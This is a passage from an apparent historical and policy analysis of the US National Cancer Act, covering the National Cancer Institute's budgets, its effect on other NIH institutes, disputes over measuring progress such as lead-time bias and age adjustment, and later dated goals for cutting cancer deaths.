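| 2026 | 11,466 | 4,531 | 7,352 | 64% |
| 2027 | 11,537 | 7,353 | not settled | – |

Congress gave more than the president requested in 38 of the 53 fiscal years from 1974 to 2026. The by-pass figure may have helped, but presidents may also have requested little because they expected Congress to add more. Congress has followed the by-pass figure much less closely than the president's request. In the mid-1990s directors asked for over 60 per cent more than they received. Apart from 1976, when the official table counts three extra months, Congress has exceeded the by-pass figure only in 1984 and 2017, and in 2017 only because of separate money for the Cancer Moonshot.

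Even the proposed increases are hard to interpret, because the National Cancer Institute changed the baseline it measured them from. For 2026 it proposed an increase of $2.2 billion, including $534 million for treatment research and $338 million for prevention. It added this to an earlier proposal of $9.3 billion, which was about $2 billion more than Congress had appropriated. For 2027 the institute measured from the actual appropriation. Becker's Hospital Review's *NCI proposes $4.3B budget increase for FY 2027* reported that the proposed increase had almost doubled, although the total proposed budget had risen by less than 1 per cent.

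### The cost to the other institutes

Throughout the 1971 hearings, the programme's supporters promised that money for cancer would not come from other medical research, but according to Rettig, by 1976 it had. The cancer institute's share of the money for the NIH's research institutes and divisions rose from 19.7 to 34.6 per cent in five years. The share of the heart institute, which got its own version of the cancer law in 1972, stayed at about a sixth. The share for the rest fell from half to two-fifths. The budget of the institute of general medical sciences, which funded much of the basic biology on which cancer research depends, rose from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut after inflation.

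Benno Schmidt and the other supporters replied that nobody could prove the money had come from other research. They had a point, since the combined budgets of the institutes other than cancer and heart disease grew by about 40 per cent, roughly in line with consumer prices. Most of the institutes' budgets had also been stagnant before the cancer campaign. According to the National Institutes of Health's *The NIH Almanac*, the general medical sciences budget fell by 9 per cent in 1970, when the cancer institute's was falling too. Schmidt and Frank Rauscher, the cancer institute's director, also lobbied the White House and Congress for more money for the other institutes. But the by-pass gave them a direct route to the president for cancer, which the other institutes lacked.

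The NIH also lost much of its leadership. Because the Act made the cancer institute's director a presidential appointee, Congress had to give the NIH director, his nominal superior, the same status. After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked nearly 2,000 senior officials to resign. The White House announced that Robert Marston, the NIH director, wished to return to private life, although he had given no indication of this. His two deputies resigned within about a year, both blaming the administration's attitude to research. The government fired Marston's successor, Robert Stone, in January 1975, partly because he had become an advocate for medical research when the health secretary wanted an emissary.

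The first dismissal was at the cancer institute. Schmidt, acting for the new advisory board, fired its director, Carl Baker, and had replaced him with Rauscher by early May 1972, less than five months after Nixon signed the Act. That was far too soon to judge progress against cancer. Rettig attributes the wider turmoil at the NIH to several causes, including the cancer law, but none of the dismissals he describes resulted from a missed target.

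### Who could hold the programme to account

The Act had made the National Cancer Advisory Board and the President's Cancer Panel the programme's overseers, but in practice the panel ran the programme. Its chairman, Schmidt, had led the consultants in 1970 and helped to choose the board's first members. One former board member said in 1974 that Schmidt was the head of the programme and Rauscher his executive director, and Rauscher did not disagree. Schmidt's constant questions forced the institute's staff to defend their work more often than ever before. A former NIH official thought he had grown from a narrow partisan into a restraining influence, but he was reporting to the president on a programme that was largely his own.

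The board worked hardest on the virus contracts, where Norton Zinder's committee had found conflicts of interest clear enough to act on. By June 1975, a subcommittee was able to approve the managers' changes.

Congress had wanted the new comprehensive cancer centres spread across the country, so that most people would live within 120 miles of one. In early 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported that the first 17 centres did not achieve this. The institute could designate centres only at institutions with established scientific excellence, which are not evenly spread. The centres had also failed to become places where local doctors could see the latest methods, partly because the institute had given them no clear guidelines. Congress's aims of scientific excellence and geographic spread conflicted, but outsiders could show the effect because spread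 could be measured by distance.

The cancer control programme, which was meant to bring proven methods from laboratories to ordinary hospitals, came closest to being judged by patient outcomes. Rettig proposed measuring it against the campaigners' claim that giving every patient the existing methods could raise five-year survival from a third to a half. The programme's budget grew from $5 million to $34 million in one year. But doctors disagreed about which existing methods were best, so it was hard to say which ones the programme should spread.

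Overseers also had no agreed way to choose between cure and prevention. The Act's only goal was to reduce cancer, and supporters of either approach could claim to be doing that. Critics argued that chemicals in the environment caused most cancers, and that the institute should give regulators the evidence to remove them. The institute had paid little attention to its work on such chemicals until 1974, and its managers were reluctant to fight the chemical industry.

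### Better reports and better hearings

Rettig thought it entirely fair for the public to expect fewer illnesses and deaths, since the campaigners had claimed that cancer research was close to major advances. He found that almost nobody gave the public a usable answer about whether this was happening. The institute's internal reports were too long and detailed, while the annual reports to the president and Congress from the director, the board and the panel were superficial. Congressional hearings were cursory and uncritical, and press releases about new findings were often too optimistic.

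He made three proposals:

- Anyone announcing a result from research that the institute had funded would follow a fixed format. The announcement would state whether the work was in the laboratory, in animals or in patients, what stages remained, how long they might take, how many people had that type of cancer, and what would change if the most optimistic hopes came true.
- Congress would publish its own annual report on five-year survival for each type of cancer, independently of the institute, and question the experts at a joint hearing. It would include how common each cancer was, so that readers could tell progress against a rare cancer from progress against a common one.
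- Congress would plan a thorough review for 1981, after ten years of the programme. By then it would have spent $7 billion to $8 billion, more than three times what the institute had received in the previous 35 years.

These were sensible reforms, and the first would improve medical news today. But the survival report would have relied on a proxy measure without a target. Members of Congress would have learned whether survival was rising or falling, and they would still have had to decide whether the change was enough.

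The hearings would probably have stayed gentle anyway. Rettig expected the 1978 renewal of the Act to be perfunctory, and he quoted a senior aide to Representative Paul Rogers: "Cancer is carved in stone. Nothing is going to happen this year."

### Did the vague goal protect the budget?

One might conclude from the aide's remark that a programme can't be cut if it can't be finished. Apollo landed on the Moon and NASA's budget shrank, while the cancer institute never reached a point where Congress could declare its work done. Since 1971 the institute's funds have rarely fallen by more than a few per cent in a year. The worst recent cut was $255 million in 2013, part of automatic cuts across the government.

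Comparison with the other institutes weakens this argument. The cancer budget grew faster than any other institute's between 1971 and 1977. From 1977 to 2026 it grew ninefold, more slowly than the budgets of all ten other institutes that existed in 1977, if one counts the money that Congress now transfers to general medical sciences from other health programmes. The heart institute's budget grew tenfold, the eye institute's fourteenfold, and that of the infectious disease institute, which took on AIDS, nearly fiftyfold. The cancer institute received almost 20 per cent of the NIH's research money in 1971, and between 15 and 16 per cent of the whole agency's funds in 2026. The campaign appears to have brought one large increase, which later budgets preserved, but no lasting advantage in growth.

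Fear of cancer is another possible explanation. In a statement on the 2027 budget, CLC (2026), a coalition of patient and professional groups, expected more than 2.1 million diagnoses that year. But Americans also feared cancer in the late 1960s, when the institute's budget was stuck at around $180 million. It seems to have taken organisers such as Mary Lasker to turn that fear into money.

Lobbying better explains the timing of the first increase, and it never stopped. AACI's *Securing the Future of Cancer Research* (2025), a briefing for cancer researchers visiting Congress, asked for at least $7.934 billion for 2026, and the researchers got $7.35 billion. The request appeared under the heading "We Are Closer Than Ever to Ending Cancer". A vague goal does help lobbyists here, because they can make the same claim again next year.

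In 2024 about three-quarters of the National Cancer Institute's spending went to outside bodies, including 83 grants for cancer centres. Congress removed the original limit of fifteen centres in 1974. A member of Congress who votes to cut the institute's budget may be cutting funds for a hospital in their own state. But the rest of the NIH spends its money in much the same way, supporting more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 institutions.

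The 2026 budget allows a rough test of these explanations. The administration asked for $4.53 billion for the cancer institute, a cut of 37 per cent, and for a cut of 41 per cent to the NIH as a whole. It also wanted to merge or abolish most of the 24 research institutes, leaving eight. Congress refused, and the law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 kept the existing institutes and raised funding by 1.0 per cent for the NIH and 1.8 per cent for the cancer institute. Cancer did slightly better than most, but Congress also protected the dental and eye institutes, which suggests that its members were defending medical research in general and the places that do it. For 2027 the president requested $7.353 billion for the cancer institute, almost exactly what Congress had given it for 2026.

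Even so, Congress had more control over the total amount of money than over how it was used. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more of its grants several years in advance, so the same money supported fewer new projects. The agency estimated that it could support 6,095 new competitive grants that year, down from 10,086 in 2024. Congress kept the practice from growing in the 2026 law but did not end it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

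The Cancer Moonshot is a closer comparison because it funded research on the same disease at the same institute. In 2016 Congress promised it $1.8 billion over seven years and provided the full amount. The funding ended on schedule after 2023, and the institute's appropriation fell by $96 million the next year, although President Biden had asked Congress to make the Moonshot money part of the regular budget. The end date in the law seems to have affected funding more than public feeling about cancer did.

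The lack of a defined endpoint probably protected the institute from being closed, but it did little to protect its budget from inflation and may have made inflation harder to resist. In 1962 Brainerd Holmes told Kennedy that another $400 million would bring the Moon landing forward by about six months. In its *Budget and Research Priorities* for 2009, the cancer institute asked for $5.2 billion to keep its work at the same level, or $6 billion to make faster progress. It could not say how much sooner the larger sum would bring the conquest of cancer, and Congress gave it $4.97 billion in its regular budget.

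## Is the war being won? Fifty years of disputed measures

Anyone carrying out the ten-year review that Rettig proposed would first have had to decide what to count. The Act called for fewer people to get cancer, suffer from it and die of it, and each of these goals needs different measures.

*Incidence* is the number of new cancer cases diagnosed per 100,000 people each year. *Mortality* is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people each year. *Five-year survival* is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis.

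Cancer death rates are hard to compare between decades because cancer kills mostly older people and the American population has been ageing. To get *age-adjusted mortality*, statisticians take the death rate in each age group and work out what the overall rate would be if the country had a fixed mix of ages, such as that of 1980. If the adjusted rate rises, people of a given age have, on average, become more likely to die of cancer.

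From the 1950s to the 1980s, these measures conflicted. Cancer incidence and mortality both rose, but so did five-year survival, which seemed to show progress.

### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Suppose a cancer kills everyone who has it at the age of 70. Patients go to the doctor when they feel ill, at 67, and die three years later, so five-year survival is zero. If a screening test finds the cancer at 64, patients still die at 70, but that is now six years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100 per cent. Nobody lives longer, and everyone knows about the disease for three more years. Epidemiologists call this effect *lead-time bias*. The General Accounting Office's *Cancer Patient Survival* (1987) includes a similar example.

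*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. Suppose that 100 people in a city develop a dangerous cancer each year, and 50 of them are alive five years later. A new test then finds another 100 growths a year that look the same under the microscope but would have stayed harmless. All the people with harmless growths survive, so five-year survival rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although 50 people still die. Recorded incidence also doubles. Treatment therefore seems to have improved, and the disease seems to have become much more common, when neither has happened.

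Doctors can try to avoid lead-time bias by comparing only patients whose cancers have reached the same stage, but better scanners can distort that comparison too. Suppose three patients with early cancers live 10, 10 and 7 years, an average of 9, and three with advanced cancers live 4, 3 and 2 years, an average of 3. A new scanner then shows that the cancer of the patient who will live 7 years has already spread, so doctors reclassify it as advanced. The averages rise to 10 and 4 years, even though every patient lives exactly as long as before.

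These effects also appear in real data. In 1974, the wives of the President and the Vice President disclosed that they had breast cancer. A large screening campaign followed, and reported cases jumped for a year without a matching change in deaths. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar of Harvard and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa concluded that doctors had been counting some benign and borderline growths as cancers.

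Their best evidence came from randomised trials of lung cancer screening. Doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier, judged more of them operable and reported much higher survival, but about as many people died as in the unscreened group.

### "Losing the war"

Bailar and Smith began their May 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by showing how many different answers the official statistics could support.

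| Measure | Period | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–82 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–82 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–82 | 170.2 | 185.0 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–81 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Patients alive after five years | 1973–78 | 38.5% | 40.1% | +4.2% |
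| The same, relative to other people | 1973–78 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

The figures for new cases and survival cover white Americans only. The last row gives relative survival, which is the patients' survival rate divided by that of people of the same age and sex in the general population, since some patients would have died of other causes anyway. This adjustment adds about nine percentage points. Congress had recently heard that the country was about to reach a five-year survival rate of 50 per cent, and Bailar and Smith pointed out that this was true only for relative survival among white patients.

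In "Progress Against Cancer?" (1986), John Bailar and Elaine Smith wrote that one could convey any impression "from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster" by choosing among measures of progress. They chose age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined because it accounts for a growing and ageing population, depends little on how hard doctors look for tumours, and prevents anyone from picking the cancers that suit their argument. By this measure the country was "losing the war against cancer", and they judged 35 years of effort, mostly on treatment, to be a qualified failure. They wanted more of the money to go to prevention.

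Some colleagues had urged Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, since smoking caused nearly all of the increase. Without it, the 8 per cent rise in mortality since 1950 became a fall of 13 per cent. Bailar and Smith replied that they should then also leave out stomach and cervical cancer, where deaths had fallen for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Without all three, the rate had changed by less than 1 per cent in thirty years.

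Whether lung cancer belongs in the total depends on what the programme was for. Someone who thinks its purpose was to find better treatments may find it unfair to blame it for the effects of cigarettes. But the Act also aimed to reduce the number of people who got cancer, and by that standard the programme failed at part of its job when lung cancer became more common.

### The replies

Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, told its advisory board that the article was "irresponsible, purposefully misleading", according to a headline in The Cancer Letter. In a calmer letter to the journal, he and David Korn of Stanford objected to judging a complex programme by one number. They also argued that the number was out of date, because special funding had begun only in 1972 and, for many cancers, deaths in 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment from 1972 to 1975.

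Bailar and Smith answered that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis. The main exception was breast cancer, which accounted for only 9 per cent of cancer deaths, so any major improvement in treatment by 1981 should have been visible in the 1983 death figures. They were right about treatments already in wide use. DeVita and Korn had a stronger case about research, because a laboratory finding from 1972 could hardly have become a common treatment by 1982. But if so, it was also too early in 1986 to call the Act a success, yet the institute was citing survival rates as evidence of progress.

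Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas raised a different objection, that averaging all ages together hid progress among the young. They found that cancer mortality had fallen between 1950 and 1980 in every age group under 50 and risen in every older group. They suspected that some of the increase among older people reflected better record-keeping, since doctors in 1950 had attributed many more deaths to senility.

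Bailar and Smith replied with the absolute numbers. Among people aged 30 to 34, annual deaths had fallen by 31 per cent, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000. Among those aged 65 to 69, they had risen by 21 per cent, from 597.6 to 722.7. In absolute terms, the increase was 16 times the decrease, and it remained much larger after they adjusted for the number of people of each age.

R. P. Wise of the Food and Drug Administration suggested measuring cancer's toll by the years of life lost before the age of 65. By that measure, the toll had fallen by 4.1 per cent between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this treated some lives as worth less than others and left out everyone who died after 65. No statistical method can settle how much it matters to save someone of 32 rather than someone of 67, and neither the Act nor the panel's report had answered that question.

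### The auditors decline to give a verdict

A year before the article appeared, Representative Ted Weiss of New York had asked the General Accounting Office whether the improvement in survival was real or "a statistical mirage". The auditors studied twelve common cancers from 1950 to 1982. For each, they interviewed groups of specialists at two leading cancer centres and compared published survival rates with trends in new cases, deaths and treatment.

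Stomach cancer shows how this worked. Survival had apparently improved from 12 to 15.7 per cent, but new cases and deaths had fallen equally sharply, and doctors had no better way to detect or treat the disease. If a larger share of patients had been surviving, deaths should have fallen faster than cases. The auditors concluded that survival had not improved.

These are some of their other findings, with the published five-year survival rates for white patients:

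| Cancer | 1950 | 1982 | GAO's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemias | 10% | 33% | Dramatic improvement in acute forms; slight or none in chronic forms |
| Prostate | 43% | 71.1% | Moderate improvement, considerably less than reported |
| Breast | 60% | 74.6% | Slight improvement, considerably less than reported |
| Colon | 41% | 52.8% | Slight improvement |
| Lung | 6% | 11.6% | Slight improvement in one type; none in the others |

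The gains were largest in rarer cancers and smallest in the common ones. More patients were living longer than in 1950, which was clearly progress, but they were a small share of all cancer patients. The auditors wrote that they could not give a single answer on whether there had been much progress, since that would mean calling one point of view more legitimate than the other, and they left the choice to their readers.

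The health department described the review as "opinion, not fact". The criticism had some merit, because the judgements came partly from interviews and the auditors had not calculated how much each bias had inflated any rate. But the interviewees were specialists at leading cancer centres, who had no obvious reason to belittle their own treatments. The department also objected to the phrase "the war on cancer". The phrase had helped to win support for the programme, but by the second half of the 1980s officials said the cancer institute did not use it.

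Weiss said that the review raised serious questions about the programme, and the institute's officials hotly denied this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Early Detection, Diagnosis Cited in Cancer Gains*. The department nevertheless accepted the auditors' only recommendation and agreed to describe the possible biases whenever it published survival rates. The same biases would have affected the annual survival report that Rettig proposed.

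The Senate next asked the institute to convene a committee on how to measure progress. In 1990 the committee recommended tracking deaths, new cases and survival, along with signs of future change, such as a fall in smoking, and advances in knowledge. These measures were sensible, but the committee set no target and gave no rule for weighing them, and its advice came 19 years after the Act. Counting advances in knowledge as progress would also make the institute unlikely ever to report failure.

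Twenty years after the Act, GAO's *Breast Cancer, 1971-91* (1991) reported that many patients were living longer and better. But GAO expected more women to get breast cancer, and more to die of it, in the coming year than two decades earlier.

### The 1997 argument over 1 per cent

Bailar returned to the subject with Heather Gornik of the University of Chicago in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). Samuel Broder, who had directed the cancer institute until 1995, suggested the title. The paper's figures begin in 1970, just before the Act. Age-adjusted mortality rose 6 per cent, from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 200.9 in 1994, but it had fallen 1 per cent since its peak of 203.0 in 1991.

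The National Cancer Institute had calculated a fall of 2.6 per cent. In a statement that week, the institute (1997) gave two reasons why its figure differed from Bailar and Gornik's. It had included preliminary figures for 1995, and it had adjusted for age using the 1970 population, whereas Bailar and Gornik had used the 1990 population.

The choice of population matters when death rates among the young and the old move in opposite directions. Suppose that annual deaths fall by 20 per 100,000 among younger people and rise by 100 per 100,000 among older people. If one person in ten is old, the overall rate falls by 8, but if two in ten are old, it rises by 4, even though the death rates at each age are the same in both cases. The institute had used the 1970 population for years to keep its figures comparable, and it acknowledged that choosing an earlier year made the fall in the 1990s look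 larger. Both sides agreed that mortality was falling and would probably continue to fall.

They disagreed more about what had caused the changes. Bailar and Gornik thought that most came from people getting fewer cancers or from doctors finding them earlier. Among women aged 55 and over, the death rate from lung cancer had almost quadrupled since 1970, but smoking had since declined, and they expected mortality to follow. They attributed the improvement in children, whose death rates had fallen by about half since the 1970s, entirely to treatment. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. The institute replied that better use of chemotherapy, surgery and radiation was also helping, and that early detection was useless without an effective treatment.

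Bailar and Gornik again called for moving money to prevention. Their evidence only partly supports this. Smoking less prevents lung cancer, and smear tests prevent cervical cancer, but they acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to prevent most cancers and that prevention research might prove as disappointing as treatment research. In an interview Bailar suggested giving prevention two-thirds of the institute's budget, a figure he called a "rubber number" when The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at it.

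### The record to 2026

Cancer mortality did continue to fall. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual paper (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), puts the number of deaths averted by 2023 at 4.8 million. An accompanying editorial of the same title (Lara and Hershman, 2026) uses the Society's data to report a 34 per cent drop in the death rate since 1991. Five-year survival has reached 70 per cent, up from about half in the mid-1970s (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

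The Society arrives at the 4.8 million by comparing actual deaths with the number expected if the death rate had stayed at its 1991 peak. Starting from the peak makes the improvement look larger. The rate in 1991 was 7 per cent higher than in 1970, so the fall measured from just before the Act is closer to 30 per cent. That is still a large improvement, and lead-time bias and overdiagnosis cannot explain it, because it is a fall in the death rate.

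The American Cancer Society expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, more than twice as many as in 1962. The number of deaths has risen because the population has grown and aged, even though the risk of dying of cancer at a given age has fallen. Politicians can still cite the number of deaths to argue that the war is being lost, or the lower risk to argue that it is being won.

The date of the judgement matters as much as the measure. The death rate was still rising in 1976, the target year for victory in Rooney's resolution, and in 1986. It began to fall only 20 years after the Act. Anyone judging by mortality would have had to call the programme a failure in 1976 or 1981, but would call it at least a partial success today.

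### What heart disease suggests

Heart disease, on which nobody declared war in 1971, offers a comparison. David Mann, a doctor, noted in a 1986 letter to the journal that between 1964 and 1979 age-adjusted death rates fell by 25.9 per cent for heart disease and 42.2 per cent for stroke, while cancer mortality rose by 6.9 per cent. The decline in heart disease deaths began well before the heart institute got its own law in 1972.

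Mann thought that success against heart disease might have made cancer look worse, because people who would once have died of heart attacks were living long enough to die of cancer. Age adjustment removes most of this effect, since the survivors also add to the number of living people in each age group. Some of it remains because many of the survivors were smokers, who were more likely than others to get cancer.

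Deaths from heart disease used to fall faster than deaths from lung cancer, but that has since reversed. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* covers 1999 to 2024. Among men, deaths from ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by blocked arteries, fell by 4.4 per cent a year up to 2011, or about 42 per cent in total, while lung cancer deaths fell by 2.3 per cent a year. From 2012 to 2024, lung cancer deaths fell by 4.4 per cent a year and heart disease deaths by only 2 per cent.

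Doctors can measure and lower a patient's blood pressure, so for decades they could detect and treat this risk of heart disease in people who felt well. Most cancers have no similar measure. Donald Gemson of Columbia University cited an analysis that credited changes in how people live with more than half of the decline in heart deaths. Quitting smoking reduces the risk of a heart attack within a few years, but its effect on lung cancer takes much longer to appear. The comparison with heart disease therefore does not show that cancer research was badly run. It does show that a large fall in deaths is possible without a national crusade, so the fall in cancer deaths is not by itself evidence that the crusade worked.

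### What the Act can take credit for

Siegel and colleagues attribute the averted deaths largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The Act has a different claim on each.

The War on Cancer can claim the least credit for the decline in smoking. The share of American men who smoked fell from 52 per cent in 1963 to about 35 per cent in 1983, and the decline began before the National Cancer Act. Bailar and Smith described the anti-smoking effort of those years as half-hearted. The National Cancer Institute paid for some of the research on tobacco, but much of the change came from warnings, taxes, and smokers deciding to stop.

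Progress in treatment is harder to divide between the Act and earlier work. Among children under five, annual cancer deaths fell from 11.1 per 100,000 in 1950 to 4.4 in 1982 and 1.9 in 2013, according to the National Cancer Institute's *SEER Cancer Statistics Review 1975-2014*. More than half of the fall came before 1982, and doctors supported by the institute had developed the drug combinations behind the early gains in childhood leukaemia in the 1960s, before the Act. Because research takes so long to reach patients, the Act probably gets credit for some earlier work and not yet for some of the research it supported.

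The 1970 panel was right to include immunology among its promising leads, but progress was slow. GAO found that treatments using the immune system had made no significant contribution to survival by 1982. The first of the modern drugs that release the immune system's brakes reached American patients in 2011, about 40 years after the panel met, and such drugs are now standard for many lung cancers. Drug companies developed and sold them, relying on decades of university research, much of it funded by the government.

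Some estimates cover only particular parts of the effort. CancerNetwork, a news site for cancer doctors, reported that better survival among patients at the same stage accounted for 174,000 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2019. Comparing patients at the same stage is meant to separate the effect of treatment from that of early detection, though better scanners could inflate the estimate by moving patients between stages. Lara and Hershman cite a study crediting the institute's network of clinical trials with 14.2 million extra years of life since 1980, at a federal cost of $326 per year of life. Both work at cancer centres with an interest in such funding, and the $326 excludes what companies spent developing the drugs and what patients and insurers paid for them.

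Still, the trials are one of the better arguments for public money. Lara and Hershman report that federally funded trials over the past two decades were more likely than company trials to study children, rare cancers, combinations of treatment types, and ways of giving patients less treatment. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might show patients need less of their drug.

None of these estimates can show what would have happened without the Act. The institute already existed, and its budget might have grown anyway, if more slowly. The closest comparison is with other rich countries. A World Health Organization study of 28 of them, including the United States, found much the same pattern between 1960 and 1980. Cancer mortality rose by 19 per cent among men, mainly because of lung cancer, and fell by 2 per cent among women. The study period includes only the Act's first nine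 years, too few for most of its research to have reached patients, but the results suggest that cigarettes influenced early judgments of the war more than anything Congress did.

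## Later cancer targets with numbers and dates

In 1984, under Vincent DeVita, the National Cancer Institute adopted the goal of halving the age-adjusted cancer death rate, from 168 per 100,000 people in 1980 to 84 in 2000. Two years later, John Bailar and Elaine Smith declared that the country was losing the war on cancer. Their death rate for 1982 was higher, at 185, because they adjusted to a different mix of ages. The institute, the American Cancer Society and the White House have since announced several more targets with dates.

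### Half the death rate by 2000

The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* described in June 1984 how the National Cancer Institute planned to halve the cancer death rate by 2000. Its planners expected 575,000 Americans to die of cancer that year if the rate did not change, so halving it would prevent about 288,000 deaths. They attributed 173,000 of these to better treatment, 86,000 to less smoking and 29,000 to healthier diets. The treatment estimate required no new discoveries, only that doctors everywhere adopt the best existing methods, much as Sidney Farber had proposed to the Senate in 1971.

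To meet the goal, DeVita's staff also asked for $1.445 billion for fiscal 1986, compared with the president's request of $1.1 billion for the year before, and for more than $2 billion by 1990. The newsletter's editors thought this might be the first time that an institute of the National Institutes of Health had tied its budget request to a number of lives. If Congress gave less and too many people still died, they wrote, it might be possible to identify which measures had been underfunded and who was to blame. That was more accountability than any earlier cancer goal had offered, but the editors considered only the possibility that Congress would provide too little money, not that the institute's planners had miscalculated how much was needed.

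The sum was open to doubt because the planners relied on an estimate that diet caused 35 per cent of cancer deaths, for which the plausible range was 10 to 70 per cent, and trials of better diets were still under way. In 1984 treatment was to provide 30 of the 50 percentage points, but DeVita's 1986 article *The Next Fifteen Years* attributed only half of the reduction to treatment and 3 points to screening, which the 1984 sum had not included. The total was still 50, which suggests that the planners chose the round number first and fitted the parts to it.

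The wording of the target changed too. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, the report that the institute's advisory board approved in 1985 promised to halve the *projected* death rate for 2000. That projection allowed for a continuing rise in smoking-related cancers, so half of it would have been more than 84 deaths per 100,000 people, which was half the 1980 rate. A year later, DeVita was still promising to halve the 1980 rate. The report did contain some useful intermediate objectives, such as cutting the share of adults who smoked from about 34 to 15 per cent and raising the share of women aged 40 to 70 who had a yearly mammogram from 15 to 80 per cent.

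By 1989 the death rate was about 170, slightly higher than when the goal began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'War on Cancer' Strategy Challenged by Critics*. DeVita, who had left the institute the year before, complained that the focus on "body counts" obscured the solid groundwork, although his own budget request had relied on a count of 288,000 lives.

The institute never got the money it had planned on. Even its 1996 appropriation was worth less than $2 billion in 1990 dollars. By then the government had more modest ambitions. One of its official health objectives for 2000 was to slow the rise in lung cancer deaths, according to NIH's *Healthy People 2000 Midcourse Review and 1995 Revisions*.

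After critics accused it of promising too much, the institute stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010) found in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* that even in 2006 the death rate was only 21 per cent below its peak among men and 12 per cent below it among women. DeVita had predicted in 1986 that the benefits of newer treatments would show up in the death figures early in the 1990s. The rate did start to fall then, though the decline in smoking also contributed.

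### The American Cancer Society's challenge

In 1996 the board of the American Cancer Society, a charity, challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate by 2015 from its apparent peak in 1990. The epidemiologist Tim Byers and others had calculated the figure from what was then known about prevention and other factors. Richard Wender, the society's chief cancer control officer, told MedPage Today (2016) that the goals were meant to guide the society's own investments and had served as a sort of report card. The challenge came with no government money, and the society said from the start that no single organisation could meet it.

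In 1998 the society added a target of cutting the rate of new cases by 25 per cent between 1992 and 2015. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported that, at about the halfway point, researchers found new cases falling by about 0.6 per cent a year, half the necessary pace. The society publicly predicted that it would also achieve only about half of the planned fall in deaths.

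The forecast was accurate. Byers, Wender and colleagues (2016), in *The American Cancer Society challenge goal to reduce US cancer mortality*, put the death rate in 2015 at 26 per cent below the 1990 rate. They also broke the result down by type of cancer:

| Cancer | Fall among men | Fall among women |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
| Prostate | 53% | – |
| Breast | – | 39% |
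| All others | 13% | 17% |

The country came close to the goal for cancers that doctors already knew how to prevent, detect early or treat, apart from lung cancer among women. It fell far short for most others. The authors concluded that the country needed both new discoveries and fuller use of existing ones, and their breakdown indicates which cancers need which.

The review was not independent, since Byers was assessing progress toward a target he had helped set. The society preferred to call the result a "glass half full", and the 2015 figure was extrapolated from the previous five years. But anyone could check the death rates, and Byers and his coauthors did not change the measure or the baseline to make the result look better.

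In a press release, the American Cancer Society (2016) advised setting goals that go beyond what will happen anyway but are not so unrealistic that they paralyse people. A federal target for 2020, which called for death rates from selected cancers to fall by 10 to 15 per cent from 2007, shows the danger of aiming too low. In *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality*, Weir, Thompson and colleagues (2015) extended existing trends and predicted that falling rates would meet targets of this kind, even though the number of deaths among men would rise by 15 per cent. Meeting a target that trends would reach anyway does not show that extra effort worked.

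Three years later, the American Cancer Society (2019) set its next target, a 40 per cent fall in the death rate between 2015 and 2035. It arrived at the number by applying the trend among college graduates to everyone. This is better evidence than the institute had in 1984, because a large group of Americans was already following that trend. But the new goal requires the death rate to fall by 2.5 per cent a year, only slightly less than the 2.7 per cent required by the society's previous goal, when the country managed 1.2 per cent.

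### "Suffering and death" by 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon, was due to become president of the American Cancer Society when he took over the National Cancer Institute instead. On 11 February 2003 he told the institute's advisory board that the institute would "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015, the year by which the society hoped to halve the cancer death rate. The board members asked nothing about the goal and talked about grants, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). In an interview, von Eschenbach compared the goal to putting a man on the Moon in a decade.

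He insisted he was not promising a cure. In Miller's *2015* (2003), an interview that the institute published, he said doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people could live with them as they do with diabetes. He expected progress to be exponential, like the value of a penny that doubles every day and is worth 64 cents on day 7 but more than $5 million on day 30. He told the board that cancer research was at about day 20.

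His best evidence of this growth was the number of published papers on cancer, a poor proxy for treatments. It had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million, doubling roughly every nine years. Getting from day 20 to day 30 takes ten doublings, so at that pace the million-dollar day would arrive in the 2090s.

In June von Eschenbach went back to the board and asked for criticism. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) printed the exchange. Susan Love, a surgeon, asked how he would measure success and what would allow him to say "We did it". He replied that the institute would have to develop the metrics, but that deaths from cancer would eventually fall to zero. He said there would be no written plan, because he did not believe in plans that people put on a shelf, and described his method as "ready, fire, steer".

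Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist on the board, thought the goal was feasible because childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer had quickly gone from almost certainly fatal to usually curable once new drugs arrived. These successes were real, but all were in rarer cancers, where government auditors had already found the largest gains. Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science, told The Cancer Letter that the promise could lead to "regret in 2016". He thought the 1976 deadline had done little harm, but that a loss of credibility was real and reduced political influence.

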